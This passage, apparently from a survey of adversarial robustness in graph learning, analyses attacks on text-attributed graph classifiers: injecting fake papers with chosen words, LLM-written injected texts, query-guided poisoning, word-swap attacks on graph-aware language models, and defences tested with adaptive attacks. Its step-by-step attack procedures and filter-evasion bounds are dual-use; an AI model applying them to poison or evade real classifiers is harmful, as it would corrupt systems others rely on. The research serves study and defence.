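Its abstracts are grammatical but strange. One, written from the words chosen for a paper, is titled "Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Visual Sequence Identification and Dimensional Improvement". Another, written from mostly the same words, gives the size of an improvement as "up to [X]%", with the placeholder left in.

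### How many harmful words fit?

A fake paper needs words from other topics to do harm, but it must resemble its target if the victim filters out links between dissimilar papers. Lei and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a simplified case. The target contains *k* vocabulary words, all typical of its topic. The fake paper contains *a* of these words and *b* others, all counted as harmful. It can contain at most *m* words, and its cosine similarity to the target must be at least *c* to pass the filter.

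For vectors of zeros and ones, cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts. The filter therefore requires

a / √(k·(a + b)) ≥ c

Write n = a + b for the number of words the fake paper actually uses. Then a must be at least c·√(nk), which leaves

b ≤ n − c·√(nk)

The right-hand side is zero or negative until n reaches c²k, and it rises with n from there on. The attacker should therefore use the whole budget. Setting n = m and rounding down to a whole number gives

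max b = max( ⌊m − c·√(mk)⌋, 0 )

Suppose the target contains 18 vocabulary words and the filter requires a similarity of 0.5.

| Word budget m | m − c·√(mk) | Harmful words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.29 | 3 |
| 20 | 10.51 | 10 |

A short fake paper must use all its words to resemble the target, while half the words in a longer one can be harmful. The formula stops applying when the budget exceeds k/c², which is 72 words here. A 72-word fake paper contains all 18 of the target's words and 54 harmful ones, and another harmful word would push the similarity below 0.5.

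A weaker filter allows far more harmful words. EGNNGuard, the filter in Lei and colleagues' experiments, used a threshold of 0.1. If the target and the fake paper each contain 30 vocabulary words, the formula allows 30 − 0.1 · 30 = 27 harmful words, so three shared words are enough to pass the filter. However, this bound assumes an ideal attacker. With the default limit of about 30 words, WTGIA reduced the filtered model's accuracy on Cora only from 84.6% to between 79% and 82%.

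The calculation also treats all harmful words as equally harmful. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that some words from outside the target's topic do no harm, and that each additional harmful word eventually adds less damage.

### Why larger word budgets fail in real text

According to the formula, a larger budget always helps until it reaches k/c². Embedding-level results on Cora match this, but text-level results don't. The table shows averages over the five ways of choosing links, for vectors inserted directly and for texts written by GPT-3.5. The number of words used is the budget multiplied by the share of chosen words that appeared in the text.

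| Word budget | Accuracy with vectors (%) | Accuracy with text (%) | Chosen words used (%) | Number used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 46.48 | 47.70 | 84.29 | 25 | 54 |
| 50 | 40.30 | 43.29 | 80.84 | 40 | 43 |
| 75 | 37.23 | 44.51 | 66.48 | 50 | 39 |
| 100 | 36.68 | 47.10 | 52.72 | 53 | 36 |

When the budget rose from 75 to 100 words, only about three more of the chosen words appeared in the text. A budget of 100 is unrealistic because no text in Cora contains more than about 85 of the 500 vocabulary words.

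This explains why the attack stops improving, but not why it gets worse. Lei and colleagues suggest that a language model given too many words to fit in keeps those that make a sensible text. It then probably leaves out the words that clash with the rest, which would weaken the attack because it works by mixing words from different topics. GPT-3.5 can also add vocabulary words that the attack did not choose. On PubMed, when it also had to keep to the dataset's topics, it no longer produced meaningful text at 15% of the vocabulary.

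Perplexity fell as the budget grew, even though the task became harder, because the texts left out more of the required words and so were easier to predict. Low perplexity is therefore not enough to show that a text-level attack has succeeded, and an evaluation should also report how many of the required words appear in the text.

### When the victim uses another encoder

An attacker who uploads text does not control how the victim encodes it. This problem does not appear in embedding-level experiments because the attacker and the victim share vectors.

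On Cora, WTGIA with randomly placed links reduced the accuracy of the bag-of-words victim from 86.48% to 48.32%. When the victim encoded the same texts with GTR, accuracy fell only from 87.19% to 78.15%, a drop of 9 points instead of 38. The way of choosing links that was most effective against the bag-of-words victim, reducing its accuracy to 35.33%, was the least effective against the GTR victim, which still had an accuracy of 83.77%.

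ITGIA has the opposite problem. With HAO, its texts lowered the GTR victim's accuracy to about 66%, but left the bag-of-words victim's at about 85%. The recovered texts contain few words from the vocabulary, so their bag-of-words vectors are almost empty. ITGIA didn't transfer well between language models either. A third encoder, SentenceBERT, produces dense vectors like GTR's, but the victim using it still had 85.07% accuracy under ITGIA, compared with 80.39% under WTGIA.

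The loss varies between datasets. On PubMed, the bag-of-words victim lost 41 points on average under WTGIA, and the GTR victim lost 21. On Reddit, a social network, they lost 8 and 1.4 points under one version of the attack. A result for the encoder that the attacker optimised against is therefore weak evidence about a victim whose encoder the attacker doesn't know. An evaluation of that case should include encoders that the attacker did not use.

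### ATAG-LLM: writing several texts and keeping one

WTGIA needs a surrogate's gradients to choose its words. ATAG-LLM, the attack in *Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025), instead uses GPT-4o mini to generate several readable texts and selects one by its similarity to the target. The first of its three prompts is a plain instruction to write a text unlike the target's. The second adds examples to imitate and examples to avoid. The third is an instruction to combine the examples to imitate and use their keywords. All three require the text to fit the subject and categories of the dataset.

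Each prompt runs twice for every injected node, which gives six candidates. ATAG-LLM keeps the candidate w with the lowest value of

0.9 · cos(x_w, x_target) + 0.1 · Σ p_i · cos(x_w, x_i)

The sum covers the ten nodes near the target that matter most to its prediction, each weighted by its importance p_i. The weights come from GNNExplainer, a method that estimates which parts of a graph a GNN's prediction depends on. To choose examples for the language model to imitate, the attack draws 1,000 existing texts at random and takes the two with the lowest values of the same measure.

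ATAG-LLM still uses a surrogate because GNNExplainer needs a model to explain. The attacker trains the surrogate on the true labels of 10% of the test nodes and on the surrogate's own confident predictions for other nodes. Lyu and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting because the attacker lacks the victim's training labels. But the attacker has the graph and its texts and never queries the victim, so the setting is closer to grey-box.

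They tested the attack on two Amazon product graphs, one of history books with long descriptions and one of fitness products with titles of about 22 words. The victim models encode the text with BERT, another pre-trained language model. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified when the attacker adds ten nodes, each with one link to the target. RandLLM is a baseline in which a language model writes any text on the right subject.

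| Attack | Books, GCN | Books, EGNNGuard | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA (vectors) | 42.7 | 18.3 | 40.9 | 4.8 |
| G2A2C (vectors) | 30.4 | 27.5 | 59.4 | 29.7 |
| WTGIA | 19.6 | 13.9 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| RandLLM | 30.9 | 40.0 | 37.4 | 63.0 |
| ATAG-LLM | 33.3 | 40.1 | 85.8 | 91.5 |

ATAG-LLM was much better than the baseline on fitness products but hardly better on books. With five or 20 injected books, RandLLM did slightly better against the GCN. The selection procedure therefore seems to help most when texts are short. WTGIA may have done badly because it chose words to suit a bag-of-words representation while the victim models used BERT, and because product titles have little room for the chosen words.

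RandLLM and ATAG-LLM both misled EGNNGuard, which is meant to cut suspicious links, more often than the undefended GCN. Lyu and colleagues attribute ATAG-LLM's higher success rate to how hard it is to notice, but RandLLM, which does not optimise anything, also did better against EGNNGuard in all six comparisons. Perhaps BERT gives texts on the same subject such similar vectors that the filter rarely cuts an injected link. EGNNGuard and the GCN also differ in depth, so the filter may not be the only cause.

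GNNExplainer is also supposed to determine where injected nodes attach. But each node has only one link, which in the experiments above goes to the target, so GNNExplainer determines the link only in indirect attacks, where linking to the target is forbidden. With ten injected nodes, the indirect attack misled the GCN on 43.5% of fitness products, compared with 28.1% for RandLLM, which links to a random neighbour. On books, both reached 20.3%. The two attacks also use different texts, so the comparison can't show how much the placement contributed.

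Lyu and colleagues concede that text-level attacks often do less damage than embedding-level ones, because far fewer vectors correspond to readable text. They also note that a trained sampler might choose better examples than their random one.

### GraphTextack: letting the victim's scores guide the search

GraphTextack (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) is a global poisoning attack on GNNs that use language-model encoders. The attacker queries the victim instead of using a surrogate, and sees the victim's class probabilities.

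GraphTextack adds one node at a time using an evolutionary search. Each candidate is a set of links and a class, and the new node takes its features from an existing node of that class. The number of links per new node follows the distribution in the original graph. The search starts with 30 random candidates. It keeps the best, combines pairs of them by taking some links from each, and changes some links or classes at random. After up to 50 rounds, the attacker injects the best candidate and starts again for the next node.

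Retraining the victim for every candidate would take too long, so the search uses a substitute score:

α · (average change in confidence) + β · (PageRank of the new node)

The first term is the absolute change in the victim's highest class probability after the injection, averaged over all nodes within two links of the new one. Because the change is absolute, raising the victim's confidence in a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as much as lowering it to 0.4. The second term, PageRank, measures how central the new node is in the graph. Despite its flaw, the first term strengthened the attack considerably. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, accuracy after the attack was 61.35% with both terms, 66.83% without the confidence term and 61.97% without PageRank.

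The table gives the accuracy of One-for-All, a model that encodes text with a language model, when the new nodes equal 5% of the graph. The rival in each row is the strongest of the twelve that Ma, Trivedi and Koutra tested.

| Graph | Clean accuracy (%) | GraphTextack (%) | Best rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.95 | 62.02 | 62.59 (Nettack, adapted) |
| PubMed | 71.65 | 42.05 | 43.10 (WTGIA) |
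| WikiCS | 76.31 | 61.35 | 60.95 (WTGIA) |
| OGB-arXiv | 75.44 | 66.61 | 66.67 (G2A2C) |
| OGB-products, sample | 83.51 | 69.05 | 69.51 (GANI) |

The differences from the best rival are small, and most are no larger than the variation between runs. WTGIA also performed best on WikiCS when the new nodes equalled 3% of the graph. The clean accuracy for PubMed is uncertain because another table in the paper lists 76.23% for the same model.

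A simple heuristic that links new nodes to existing ones at random, favouring those with many links, reduced accuracy on PubMed to 50.97%. This was a drop of about 21 points, compared with 30 for GraphTextack. Attacks that altered the text of existing papers without changing the links left accuracy on PubMed at 71.78% or higher.

WTGIA also transferred better to language-model encoders in these experiments than in Lei and colleagues' work. Against a GCN with the E5 encoder, it reduced accuracy on Cora from 79.98% to 69.18% with new nodes equal to 2% of the graph, and to 55.11% with 5%. Poisoning may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because the victim model here trains on the injected papers.

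The search needs many queries. With 30 candidates and 50 rounds, it may evaluate 1,500 altered graphs for each new node, or about 200,000 to add 135 papers to Cora. If each evaluation takes one query, the attack would take more than five years under a limit of 100 queries a day. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra describe the queries as lightweight and suggest storing results to avoid repeats, but they report running time instead of the number of queries.

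The GraphTextack paper lists two limitations. In some applications, an attacker may not be able to control the text and links of new nodes. Copying features from a chosen class is also a simple strategy that a more expressive method could improve. The second limitation matters here because GraphTextack writes no new text. Each injected vector has readable text behind it, but that text belongs to a paper or product already in the graph.

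### Which links can a new document create?

Authors choose what their papers cite, so a new paper can link to any earlier one. Lei and colleagues' attack adds 60 papers with 20 links each, for a total of 1,200 links, equal to 23% of those already in Cora. The average Cora paper has about four links within the dataset, so the injected papers could stand out even if their text reads well. GraphTextack avoids this by drawing the number of links from the original graph.

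On the Amazon graphs, a link means that customers frequently buy or view two products together, so uploading a listing doesn't create one. To link ten fake books to a target, an attacker would have to buy or view each of them together with the target often enough for Amazon to record a link. The budget in Lyu and colleagues' experiments includes ten nodes and ten links but none of this activity. The same applies to GraphTextack's product graph. Writing realistic text solves only part of the problem for these graphs, and a realistic budget would count transactions or page views.

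A Wikipedia author can link a new article to existing ones. Adding links in the other direction requires editing existing articles, which is a modification attack.

The injected text's links also have to make sense. Measuring the similarity between neighbours can reveal a machine-learning paper that cites articles on martial arts, but not one that cites 20 machine-learning papers for no apparent reason. None of the three teams tested whether readers think the injected texts fit their links. Researchers could show people an injected abstract with its references, ask which ones the paper has a reason to cite, and compare the answers with those for real papers.

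### How readable is the text, and who judged it?

Lei and colleagues measured readability by perplexity and also reported the share of chosen words that appeared in the generated text. Lyu and colleagues relied on prompts that require a suitable subject and length, and did not score the results. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra had no new text to score. None of them reports asking people to judge the injected texts.

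Perplexity is a weak substitute for such judgements. Lei and colleagues cut every text to 32 tokens before measuring it, because ITGIA's output was no longer than that. For the other attacks, those 32 tokens cover little more than the title and the start of the abstract, so the measure would miss a contradiction or an unfilled "[X]%" later in the abstract.

Very low perplexity can also give injected text away. Real Cora texts averaged 110, while VTGIA's averaged between 14 and 21, making them far more predictable. A filter for unusually predictable text might catch them, even though a reader might find nothing wrong with the prose. The martial-arts abstract reads well, but a curator of machine-learning papers would reject it for its subject. GraphTextack's injected papers would read exactly as well as real ones, but a check for duplicates would find them at once.

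## Evaluating graph learners that use language models

A language model can help classify a node in three ways, and some attacks that work against one arrangement cannot affect another.

### Three kinds of victim

In the first arrangement, a language model turns each node's text into an embedding and a GNN makes the prediction. The models that GraphTextack attacked, described above, were of this kind.

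In the second, a language model receives information about the graph and makes the prediction. Researchers often call this a GraphLLM. For example, SFT-neighbor is a fine-tuned language model whose prompt includes the texts of up to six neighbours. LLaGA instead uses a small trained network to convert a sequence of node embeddings into a form the language model can process.

In the third, a language model classifies a node from its own text and receives nothing about the graph.

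| What the attacker changes | GNN with language-model embeddings | Language model given graph information | Language model given only the node's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own text | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Links, after training | Affected | Affected if they change which neighbours it receives | Unaffected |
| Injected nodes, after training | Affected | Affected if it receives them | Unaffected |
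| Texts of training nodes | Affected | Affected | Affected if it trains on them |
| The list of topics in the prompt | Unaffected | Affected if its prompt has one | Affected if its prompt has one |

SFT-neighbor keeps the six neighbours with the most links, so an injected paper with a single link would rarely appear in the prompt for a well-connected target. In a sparse graph such as Cora, it would usually appear because most targets have fewer than six neighbours.

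### Poisoning 24 graph neural networks

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested the first kind of victim in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* They built 24 victim models by combining eight ways of producing embeddings with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). Two of the eight, TAPE and KEA, have GPT-3.5 write explanations or key phrases, which a smaller model then encodes. Three take embeddings directly from large models, including LLaMA-2, and three use smaller models, including E5-Large. The baseline was the same three GNNs with older "shallow" features, such as a bag of words.

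The attacker had the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but no access to the victim, which then trained on the altered data. There were six structural attacks:

- Nettack, SGA and NAG-R each targeted individual nodes, with up to five link changes per target.
- Metattack and PGA changed up to 20% of all links to lower overall accuracy, and DICE changed up to 40%.

The three text attacks altered only the texts of training nodes, which made up 10% of each graph. DeepWordBug introduces typing errors, BERT-Attack replaces words, and MAYA paraphrases.

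Ma, Wang and Yan measured robustness by accuracy and by the relative drop in accuracy:

RDA = (Acc_clean − Acc_attack) / Acc_clean

The table shows this drop in percent for GCN victims, under Metattack with 20% of the links changed and under MAYA, the most damaging text attack. A negative value means accuracy rose. The last two graphs are samples of about 12,000 products and 13,000 papers.

| Graph | Metattack: shallow | Metattack: E5-Large | Metattack: LLaMA-2 | MAYA: shallow | MAYA: E5-Large | MAYA: LLaMA-2 |
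|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7.92 | 4.51 | 5.24 | 0.59 | 1.22 | −0.02 |
| PubMed | 14.02 | 8.97 | 16.87 | 0.78 | 4.65 | 0.93 |
| OGB-products | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 11.59 | 4.16 | 9.40 | 7.93 | 4.64 | 3.90 |

They conclude that language-model embeddings make GNNs more robust, and most of their results on structural attacks support this. Under Nettack on Cora, for example, the baseline GCN's accuracy on the targeted papers fell from 85.5% to 58.2%, while the accuracy of the GCN with KEA fell from 85.1% to 67.6%.

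But there are exceptions on Tape-arxiv23. Nettack caused a larger relative drop in six of the eight enhanced GATs than in the baseline GAT, and SGA reduced the GCN with LLaMA-2 from 76.1% to 24.5%, slightly below the baseline's 24.8%. All the targets in these tests had more than ten links, so the results don't cover the sparsely connected nodes that five changes would affect most.

The relative drop also favours models that start with high accuracy. Under Metattack on Tape-arxiv23, the baseline GCN and the GCN with LLaMA-2 both lost 6.7 percentage points. The baseline started at 57.7% and the GCN with LLaMA-2 at 71.5%, so their relative drops were 11.6% and 9.4%, and the GCN with LLaMA-2 appears more robust.

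Text attacks did less harm than structural ones. The baseline's largest relative drop under a text attack was 7.9%, about half its 15.5% drop under Metattack. However, the text attacks kept the meaning of the texts they changed, and the victim model received unaltered text for every test node. Training on a paraphrase with the correct label can help, which may be why accuracy sometimes rose.

Language-model embeddings also did not always give more protection against text attacks. On PubMed, MAYA caused a larger relative drop in accuracy in 20 of the 24 enhanced models than in the baseline with the same GNN. All but one of the 24 were still more accurate than their baseline after the attack, because they had started with higher accuracy.

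### Had the language model already seen the answers?

Cora and PubMed are old public datasets, so a language model's pre-training data may include their papers and labels. This is called training-data leakage. A model that has memorized a paper's topic can classify the paper correctly however badly an attacker damages the links, and its accuracy would look like robustness in the evaluation.

Tape-arxiv23 reduces the problem because it contains only computer science papers from 2023 or later, while GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021. It does not remove the problem for every victim, because three of the eight embedding methods use models released in 2024, which could have been trained on some of these papers.

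The baseline ranked better against the enhanced models on Tape-arxiv23 than on the older graphs, as expected if leakage had helped the enhanced models on the older graphs. Ma, Wang and Yan tested this by fine-tuning E5-Large on Tape-arxiv23 with a growing share of its training data taken from the test set. Accuracy under attack rose with this share, but the relative drop in accuracy stayed about the same. The enhanced models also kept their advantage when the training data and test set did not overlap.

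They infer that the advantage comes mainly from the embeddings. The experiment supports this for E5-Large, but it simulates leakage by fine-tuning. A model like GPT-3.5, which writes explanations from what it learned in pre-training, might use a memorized answer differently.

### Changing the text at test time

Text attacks were much more effective in *TrustGLM* (2025), which tested three language models that receive graph information: LLaGA, GraphPrompter and GraphTranslator. The two text attacks, HLBB and TextHoaxer, replace a few words with words of similar meaning. They query the victim model repeatedly, using only its predicted labels, to find a version that changes the prediction while staying close to the original text.

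The structural attacks, Nettack and PR-BCD, had less access because they ran on a surrogate GCN. The victims then received the altered graph. The table compares TextHoaxer with whichever structural attack did the most harm. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Graph | LLaGA, clean | LLaGA, text | LLaGA, structure | GraphPrompter, clean | GraphPrompter, text | GraphPrompter, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
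| Cora | 87.8 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 60.5 |
| PubMed | 89.0 | 62.8 | 56.6 | 94.4 | 72.2 | 94.1 |
| OGB-products | 73.1 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 80.0 | 59.6 | 77.8 |
| OGB-arXiv | 73.2 | 53.2 | 45.7 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 69.6 |

TrustGLM's conclusion that text attacks are the most effective fits GraphPrompter, which structural attacks barely affected on PubMed, but not LLaGA, which lost more accuracy to a structural attack on three of the four graphs. The third victim model, GraphTranslator, had a clean accuracy of only 15% to 25% on every graph except PubMed, so its results are weak evidence about robustness.

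The paper contradicts itself about LLaGA, describing it as especially vulnerable to text attacks because it relies on text, but also as more resistant to them because it relies on the graph. TextHoaxer succeeded more often against LLaGA than against GraphPrompter on three graphs, which supports the first description. LLaGA's node embeddings come from text and its neighbour sequence comes from the links, so attacks on either can affect it.

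TrustGLM also attacked the prompt by shuffling the list of candidate labels or adding false ones. On a graph of Amazon computer products, adding labels from another field reduced GraphPrompter's accuracy from 78.3% to 20.9%, while LLaGA's fell only from 87.4% to 77.7%. The operator of a classifier normally writes this list, and someone who uploads a paper or a product can't edit the list. The test therefore measures sensitivity to the wording of the prompt more than exposure to an outside attacker.

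### Why the results for text attacks differ

The two studies differ in the victim model, the attack stage and the attacker's access to the model. In the poisoning study, a GNN was trained on altered texts and then classified unaltered ones. In TrustGLM, the attacker changed the text of the node being classified and tried again whenever the model's prediction stayed the same.

Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that separates some of these factors in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*. They altered the texts of test nodes with TextFooler, another attack that swaps words for similar ones. They optimised the changes against a GCN with MiniLM embeddings, then tested GCNs with three encoders on the same altered texts. The table gives the accuracy after the attack, in percent.

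| Victim's encoder | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (same as the attacker's) | 57.3 | 50.8 | 63.3 |
| Bag of words | 85.3 | 73.0 | 86.1 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 | 75.2 | 86.4 |

A GNN is therefore vulnerable to small changes in text when the attacker makes them at test time and has optimised them for the victim's encoder. TrustGLM's attacks are always optimised for that encoder because they query the victim itself. An attacker who can't query the victim and guesses the wrong encoder would do far less harm. WTGIA's injected texts depend on the encoder in a similar way.

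A realistic evaluation of text attacks therefore has to specify whether the attacker may query the victim and how often. HLBB and TextHoaxer need to submit many versions of the same text, so on a public site they face the same obstacles as the query attacks described earlier.

### A trade-off between text and structure

Lei, Yi and colleagues compared ordinary GNNs, GNNs with defences and GraphLLMs on up to ten datasets. They tested evasion attacks with inductive learning and poisoning attacks with transductive learning, which avoids the memorisation problem described in the first section. In their main attack on text, GPT-4o mini rewrote 40% of the test texts, or 80% of the training texts, so that they no longer belonged to their original classes.

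Most models resisted either structural or textual attacks, but not both. Two GraphLLMs, SFT-neighbor and GraphGPT, withstood changes to links better than most defended GNNs when the attack came after training. Both GraphLLMs did badly when the texts changed. Ordinary GCNs and LLaGA showed the opposite pattern.

GNNGuard, which cuts links between dissimilar nodes, shows how this trade-off can arise. With RoBERTa embeddings it was among the best models against structural evasion attacks, because its filter could separate good links from bad ones. But the filter relies on text, so if an attacker changes the target's text, the target may no longer resemble its real neighbours, and the filter then cuts the links that could have corrected the prediction. Under TextFooler on Cora, GNNGuard with RoBERTa had an accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 87.4% for a plain GCN.

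Poisoned texts also hurt GraphLLMs more than GNNs. SFT-neighbor's accuracy dropped by 25% on CiteSeer, compared with 5% to 10% for most GNNs. The GNN result is broadly consistent with Ma, Wang and Yan's, even though the rewritten texts here contradicted their labels. A GNN can partly compensate for the poisoning by combining a test node's clean text with that of its neighbours.

However, the rewriting attack is open to the objection that Gosch and colleagues raised about links. If a language model turns a paper on databases into one on robotics, "robotics" may be the right answer, but the evaluation still counts it as an error. A model that classifies the new text correctly therefore loses accuracy, while one that relies on the unchanged neighbours appears robust. Part of the measured trade-off may come from this scoring. TextFooler's smaller edits are less open to the objection, and GNNGuard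 did worse than a plain GCN under those too.

### SFT-auto

Lei, Yi and colleagues designed a defence, SFT-auto, to decide for each node whether its text or its neighbours deserve trust. It fine-tunes one language model on three kinds of example:

- ordinary nodes with their text, neighbours and correct class
- nodes whose text comes from a node of another class, with the label "text_attacked"
- nodes without their own text, which the model has to classify from the neighbours alone

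The share of nodes whose text is replaced is either 15% or one divided by the number of classes, whichever is smaller. For Cora, which has seven classes, this is about 14%.

At test time, the model first predicts either a class or "text_attacked" for each node. If it predicts "text_attacked", it runs again with only the node's neighbours. A separate check flags a structural attack if the node's cosine similarity to more than half its neighbours is below 0.5. In that case the model keeps the node's text and drops the dissimilar neighbours. It also drops any neighbour whose own text it has flagged.

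Suppose a medical paper cites four other medical papers and an attacker replaces its abstract with one on linguistics. The new abstract differs from every neighbour, so SFT-auto should flag it and recover the medical label from the neighbours. If the attacker instead leaves the abstract alone and adds links to six linguistics papers, more than half the neighbours are dissimilar, so SFT-auto removes those six and classifies the paper from its abstract and the other four.

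SFT-auto had more balanced results across the two kinds of attack than the other models. It also needs little more computation, since only flagged nodes need a second pass. The same procedure was much worse at detecting text attacks when it used a GCN instead of the language model.

These results may depend on how closely the training examples resemble the test attack. Both the examples and the attack replace a node's text with text from another class, which makes the node inconsistent with its neighbours. An attack that misleads the classifier by swapping a few words for synonyms would create no such obvious inconsistency. In a heterophilic graph, SFT-auto might cut good links, like other similarity-based defences, and might also discard good text.

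### BadGraph: changing text and links together

An attacker could also make the altered text and the altered links point to the same wrong class. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* to build BadGraph, an evasion attack meant to work on both GNNs and language models. The attacker sees the graph and its texts but not the victim's architecture, weights, training procedure or text encoder.

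For each target paper, BadGraph proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the graph with a GNN and retrieve the papers whose embeddings are least similar to the target's.
2. Ask a language model why the target's neighbours are linked to it, and delete the link to the most relevant neighbour.
3. Have the language model choose the least related of the retrieved papers, and link it to the target.
4. Extract a keyword that indicates the new neighbour's topic.
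5. Rewrite the target's title to include the keyword and fit that topic, while keeping some of the original words.

With retrieval, BadGraph needs only two language-model queries per target. Without it, the language model would have to judge every possible pair of papers. The GNN in the first step also serves as a kind of surrogate for the attacker, although BadGraph uses its embeddings and not its gradients.

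Chen, Wang and colleagues report that BadGraph reduced performance by up to 76.3%. That maximum comes from the combination of graph and victim on which the attack worked best. It cannot be compared with the results for Nettack or TextHoaxer above, because BadGraph may add one link, delete one link and rewrite the title of the same target. Nettack changed only links in those tests, and TextHoaxer changed only words but could query the victim. A fair comparison would use the same graphs and targets and give every attack the same two link changes, the same text edit and the same access to the victim. It would also test BadGraph with only its text edits and with only its link changes, to show how much combining them adds.

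The argument that BadGraph is hard to notice depends partly on its small effect on the graph's overall homophily. Two link changes amount to only 0.04% of Cora's links. But for a target paper with four neighbours, they remove a quarter of its original links and add one to an unrelated paper. A reader who might miss this in the whole graph could notice it on the target paper's own page.

The attack suits someone who controls the target, such as an author who can retitle a paper and change its reference list, rather than an outsider who can only upload new papers. The earlier objection about correct answers also applies, since a paper with a new title and references on another topic may partly belong to that topic.

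### Falling back on the text alone

A defender who distrusts the links can ignore the neighbours and classify each node from its own text. Injected nodes then do not affect a trained model, however many or well written they are. Accuracy under such an attack therefore cannot fall below that of the text-only classifier.

Whether the fallback is worthwhile depends on how much injected neighbours harm the model that uses them. Lei, Yi and colleagues attacked several models with WTGIA, adding links equal in number to 20% or 40% of those already in the graph. The table gives accuracy in percent.

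| Model | Added links | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, bag of words | 20% | 59.3 | 49.2 | 77.5 |
| GCN, bag of words | 40% | 47.9 | 33.3 | 75.8 |
| GraphGPT | None | 81.1 | 74.4 | 94.1 |
| GraphGPT | 20% | 75.0 | 72.8 | 92.8 |
| GraphGPT | 40% | 71.2 | 70.2 | 92.3 |
| SFT-neighbor | 20% | 79.9 | 73.5 | 94.7 |
| SFT-neighbor | 40% | 77.8 | 73.2 | 94.6 |

The bag-of-words GCN would probably benefit on Cora, where a network that ignored links reached 61.8% in Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiments, although on a different split of the data. SFT-neighbor has much less to gain. Doubling the number of added links lowered its accuracy by about two points on Cora and hardly at all on CiteSeer and PubMed, which suggests that it already relies mostly on the target's text, at least on those two graphs.

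Falling back to a text-only classifier loses the accuracy that clean neighbours would have added. Suppose a model reaches 87% accuracy with clean neighbours and 48% on attacked nodes, while the text-only classifier reaches 75%. Ignoring all neighbours then lowers accuracy by 12 points on clean nodes and raises it by 27 on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 12/39, or about 31%, of the nodes are under attack. If fewer are, the defender does better by detecting suspicious nodes and using the fallback only for those. The fallback then limits the damage only on attacked nodes that the detector catches.

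The accuracy lost by ignoring neighbours also varies between graphs. Neighbours added little accuracy for fine-tuned language models on PubMed, where the abstracts are informative, but much more on Amazon's computer and photography products. On any graph, this fallback leaves the classifier fully exposed to changes in the target's own text, and poisoned training texts can still affect it.

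## Testing defences with attacks designed against them

As described earlier, injection attacks did much more damage to models with similarity filters once HAO kept the injected nodes similar to their neighbours. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and a defence tested without one may look far more robust than it is.

Researchers who study image classifiers were the first to learn that defences need to be tested with attacks designed against them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images. A year later, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine other defences. Those seven had seemed robust because they made the attacker's gradients useless. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost no paper proposing a robust GNN had tested it against an adaptive attack.

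### How the defences work

A defence can clean the graph, change how the model trains, or change how it combines information from neighbours.

Jaccard-GCN, the word-overlap filter described earlier, cleans the graph before training. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which preserves the graph's broad patterns and loses its finer detail. This should remove many of Nettack's changes, which mostly affect the detail. ProGNN treats the links as adjustable weights and trains them together with the GNN. Extra terms in its loss keep the learned graph sparse, low-rank and close to the original, and favour links between nodes with similar features.

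GRAND changes the training. It randomly blanks out the features of some nodes, spreads the remaining features along the links, and trains an ordinary neural network to make consistent predictions across several such copies. Adversarial training instead attacks the graph during training and fits the weights θ to the altered version:

minimise over θ  [ max over permitted A′ of  loss(f_θ(A′, X), labels) ]

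RGCN, Soft-Median-GDC and the similarity filter GNNGuard, described earlier, all change the aggregation. RGCN represents each node by a bell curve instead of a single vector, and gives less weight to features with high variance. Soft-Median-GDC first recomputes the links with a version of PageRank, keeping the 64 strongest for each node. It then combines the neighbours' features with a smooth approximation of the median. In the earlier example, a fake paper with a score of −3 lowered the mean of the scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 from 0.4 to −0.45, but it would lower their median only from 0.4 to 0.3.

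Many of these defences rely on a property that distinguishes an attack's links from real ones, often identified by studying a single attack. An attacker who knows the property can choose links that match real ones on that property. If the defence adds a term to its training loss, the attacker can add the same term to the attack loss.

### Seven defences out of 49

Mujkanovic and colleagues classified 49 published defences and attacked seven: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC. They chose one from each category, usually the most cited, except for unsupervised graph cleaning, where they chose two. They made the selection before running any experiments and reported every result, so they could not have picked only the defences that broke.

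They left out adversarial training for three reasons. It needs a clean graph, which a defender facing a poisoning attack doesn't have. An adaptive poisoning attack would have to backpropagate through every attack made during training, which takes a great deal of computation. Finally, they considered it an open question whether adversarial training against link changes worked at all, since the reported gains came from other techniques used alongside it.

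The experiments used Cora-ML and CiteSeer, each split at random five times into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. They tested each defence against evasion and poisoning, in both global and local (targeted) versions. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the links. Local attacks were tested on 120 target nodes per split, 20 from each of six degree groups between 1 and 25, and the number of changes could be up to twice the target's degree.

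For comparison, they also ran non-adaptive attacks, computed on an undefended GCN and transferred to each defence. They tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, because many of the defences did badly with their published settings. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

### Six steps to an adaptive attack

Their method has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates, for example whether it filters links or adds a term to the loss.
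2. Look for obvious weaknesses with cheap methods, such as transferring an attack from a similar model.
3. Run a gradient-based attack on the defended model itself, starting with a fast one such as FGA and moving on to PGD or, for poisoning, Metattack.
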